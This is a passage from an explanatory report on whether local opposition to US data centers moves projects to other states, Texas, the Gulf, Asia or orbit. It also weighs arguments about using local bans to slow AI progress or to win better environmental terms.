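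Academic work on data center location does not address what happens to projects that communities refuse. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), for example, examines where data centers cluster. To measure displacement, researchers would have to match each cancelled project with the same developer's later ones, identify the tenant, and compare the dates when power became available. They would also have to estimate what the developer would have built anyway. Secrecy about tenants makes displacement difficult to measure.

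Data Center Watch's first report lists six blocked projects worth $17.8 billion and mentions a successor for two of them, Tract's and DC Blox's. As a very rough estimate, a third of the blocked projects had a successor, or 81 percent by value, almost entirely because of Tract. The report covers only the period up to March 2025, so other developers may have returned later, and the announced successors may not be completed.

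Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, went further and wrote that several large projects on the list had faced no local opposition and that their developers had simply proposed something similar nearby. The list does not support this. Only Tract's project clearly moved to a nearby site, and residents had opposed the original proposal.

Many projects never need a new location. As of February 2026, Sightline Climate's database had only nine cancelled projects, and most of the other troubled projects were delayed, Axios reported.

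Regional trends are suggestive but hard to interpret. Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in data center construction in the first half of 2026, according to CBRE figures reported by Vincent. The broker quoted by Bisnow had predicted that Atlanta would gain from Northern Virginia's difficulties, but also said Atlanta was already growing fast. TechRepublic's *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* reports that developers in Georgia also cancelled 6 GW of large projects in the three months to September 2025, while others kept announcing even larger ones.

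Amazon probably chose northwest Indiana for reasons other than the resistance to data centers in Chicago's suburbs. The Real Deal (2026), a real estate publication, contrasts resistance in Naperville and Lisle with Amazon's Indiana plans, which could be worth more than $15 billion. But news of those plans broke in late 2025, when the suburban resistance was only beginning.

### Texas and other places that want data centers

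Developers are looking for places with cheap land, available power and friendly officials. CoStar, a real estate data company, reports that they are pushing into rural parts of Idaho, Louisiana, Texas, Ohio and Indiana. In the Los Angeles area, the industrial city of Vernon has become an alternative to places that resist data centers. Tenants leased all of one 50 MW building there before it was finished. Nearby Monterey Park imposed a moratorium and planned a public vote, and the developers abandoned a project on a 16-acre site there, according to CoStar's *US data center backlash takes shape in Los Angeles*.

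Developers can also build on former industrial sites. Foley & Lardner's *Farris Analyzes Trends Shaping the Data Center Industry* (2026) reports growing interest in those that already have zoning, power and water. Using these sites avoids the rezoning vote that opponents most often challenge, but few are likely to have a gigawatt of power available.

Some communities have good reasons to accept data centers that others reject. Research cited in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* found that when a county gets its first large data center, total private employment rises by 3.5 to 5 percent over five to six years.

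Texas is the most important test because developers want to build so much there. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that companies have asked to connect 474 GW of new demand to the state's main grid, about 90 percent of it for data centers. That is about 427 GW, more than five times the data center capacity under active development nationwide at the end of 2025. Most of these requests will therefore probably never lead to a data center, so the length of the queue is a poor indication of how many displaced projects Texas could power.

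Even Texas has become less welcoming. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a data center audit, which Webb (2026), in *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*, called a "striking reversal" by a Republican seeking reelection. The state will deny a grid connection to any project that does not meet its requirements, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, reports that the grid operator had planned to audit several of the projects before Abbott's order.

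The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that Texas's data center audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026). The delay may be short, because *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reported in August that the grid operator aimed to finish by December. In early December, it was unclear whether it had.

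In September, Texas's utility commission also eased some of its rules for connecting data centers, dropping a proposed nonrefundable fee and giving developers more time to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Texas appears to be trying to remove speculative projects from the queue without driving away serious ones. If it succeeds, it could become a better destination for the projects that remain.

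Resistance also spreads to places where a developer might go next. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted its moratorium because of Google's plans in a neighboring town. In September, Data Center Watch counted 17 ballot measures related to data centers that had advanced in the 2026 election cycle. A developer can easily avoid a single refusal, but each additional one leaves fewer alternatives and makes the remaining sites more expensive.

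Building on federal land would free developers from most county zoning, but they would still need air permits and electricity. Moving to any new site would also delay them, because each one usually needs its own grid study and connection. A developer that already controls several sites can avoid much of this delay by building on another one sooner than planned.

### The Gulf states, Asia and orbit

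*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that opposition could push chips overseas. It says that companies can avoid places that refuse data centers, but "only up to a point", and that people have already used the shortage of American sites to justify sending large numbers of chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

This shows that the shortage has been useful as an argument, but not that any blocked American project moved to the Gulf. Gulf governments have money, energy and their own reasons to want AI data centers, so some of that capacity would exist even without opposition in the United States.

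The US government also influences whether projects move to the Gulf, because it can limit how many of the most advanced AI chips are exported there and set security conditions. A company that trains a frontier model in the Gulf must also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, in another government's territory. American officials could therefore let some projects move to the Gulf while keeping the most sensitive training in the United States.

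Building in Asia is harder than developers might hope. An industry speaker quoted in Fortune (2026) said that demand far exceeds supply there too. Asian cities with little land already have data centers 10 or 11 stories high, close to homes. The architect John Taylor described pushback in many parts of the world.

SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2, is among the companies that have proposed data centers in orbit. These would need no rezoning or water, but they would have to radiate away all their heat. A flat panel that radiates from both sides emits 2εσT⁴ watts per square meter, where ε is how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 60 °C, with ε at 0.9, the panel emits about 1,250 watts per square meter.

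Colossus 2's 1,246 MW of computing would therefore need about 1 square kilometer of radiators, ignoring any heat they absorb from the sun and the Earth. It would also need about 3 square kilometers of solar panels in constant sunlight, at 30 percent efficiency. Companies could spread the radiators and panels over many satellites, but they would have to launch all of them and keep the satellites in close communication. No orbital data center is close to that large, so companies cannot move the projects that communities are blocking today into orbit.

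### Local opposition as a way to slow AI

Some opponents want less AI, not just fewer local data centers. In *The Data Center Bankshot*, Dave Karpf calls local resistance the best tool available. He argues that it could slow AI, burst the financial bubble around it, and reset the public debate about how companies build AI and governments regulate it. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), an essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin, treats a moratorium as leverage for democratic control of AI.

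Lawsuits may give communities leverage even if they don't stop any computing, because companies that fear losing time may accept conditions they would otherwise reject. Communities have won such conditions on noise, cooling and money, as in Saline Township. But none of the settlements described above restricts how a company trains or releases an AI model.

*Why Not Take the AI Fight to the Ground*, another LessWrong post, proposes that people worried about catastrophic risk from AI ally with opponents of data centers and add clauses on AI to local bans. One such clause would forbid companies from releasing untested models in the county. The post acknowledges that a county may lack this power and presents the clause mainly as a way to make people think about testing. A critic objects in the replies that a local ban does nothing about a worldwide risk if the data center moves, and could make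 things worse if it moves beyond the reach of local law.

Masley, who also worries about advanced AI, makes the fullest case against using local opposition to slow it down. He argues that other counties usually compete for rejected data centers, and that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses that local blocks have not affected. In his view, restricting other sites would make AI slower and more expensive for the public while the most capable models kept improving. He also thinks a few huge campuses are easier to monitor than many small ones, so spreading computing across more sites could make AI harder to govern.

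The cases mostly support him on frontier sites. Project Jupiter, a planned Stargate campus, is an important exception because disputes over its gas supply may delay its opening by two years. His impression that large AI companies seldom fight local opposition is also weaker after Saline Township, where a developer sued and won a site for OpenAI. The line between training and public use is not fixed either, since a laboratory that runs short of computing for its customers may take some from research.

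Masley also cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if none of the blocked capacity went elsewhere. Under the delay formula, with fivefold annual growth, that delay corresponds to permanently losing 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the world's AI computing. A loss that small is plausible for a state with no frontier campus. A ban that removed 5 percent of the total, which might be possible in a state with several such campuses, would delay progress by about 12 days.

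A national freeze would have a much larger effect. The LessWrong essay *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* estimates that a full year without construction might delay frontier AI by "a matter of months". A simple calculation gives a similar result. If capacity normally grows from 1 to 5 units in a year, a freeze that stops half of the 4 new units leaves 3, which is a delay of about four months. A freeze that stops three-quarters of them leaves 2, a delay of about seven months. These figures apply only if none of the capacity moves abroad.

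The same essay opposes the moratorium anyway. It predicts that laboratories would use the time to do better research with their existing chips, and that the public would come to associate AI safety with weak environmental arguments. It argues instead for a treaty against superintelligence, with international monitoring of data centers. Such a treaty would be harder to verify if local opposition had pushed computing into more countries.

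### Groups that want better projects

For a group that wants cleaner air or a fairer deal, whether a relocated project is a success depends on the new site. The group gains something if a data center moves from a neighborhood to a former industrial site with a clean power supply, but other residents bear the harm if the data center moves to a district with weaker rules.

AI Now makes this argument for a national moratorium, which would give governments time to adopt protections everywhere. xAI's turbines are the best evidence for it, since the company found a more accommodating regulator but stayed close enough to affect Memphis's air. More than 200 environmental groups have also called for a national pause until regulations are in place. Whether a pause improved any project would depend on what lawmakers did with the time.

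In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier sees opposition as only a starting point. He wants governments to tax AI computation so that the public shares the profits and companies pay for more of the environmental damage. A national tax would apply wherever in the country a company built. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) is more critical of local blocks, calling them a "tempting shortcut" that leaves the work of democratic oversight undone.

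These groups' strongest evidence is the redesigns, which did not require reducing the world's supply of computing. Project Blue no longer plans to evaporate large amounts of water, and the developer at Iver accepted binding environmental commitments.

### The claim that blocks help rivals

Officials and think tanks have warned that refusing data centers helps other countries overtake the United States. President Trump has said communities that refuse them will end up poor, and his administration defended xAI's power supply partly on military grounds. After New York's pause in July 2026, R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* called the pause a setback in the competition with China. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, said the pause risked slowing AI progress in the United States.

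The Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* argues that "if one state doesn’t build data centers, another will". If that is right, New York loses jobs and tax revenue, but the United States loses little computing capacity. New York had not attracted the largest data centers before the pause, which also makes a national setback unlikely.

The argument is stronger against a national moratorium, because no other state could take the projects and companies would have more reason to build abroad. A delay of several months could also matter in a close race. Masley thinks a national moratorium could still be good policy if strict export controls kept China from catching up. Controls on chips going to the Gulf and elsewhere would also limit how much blocked capacity companies could move overseas.
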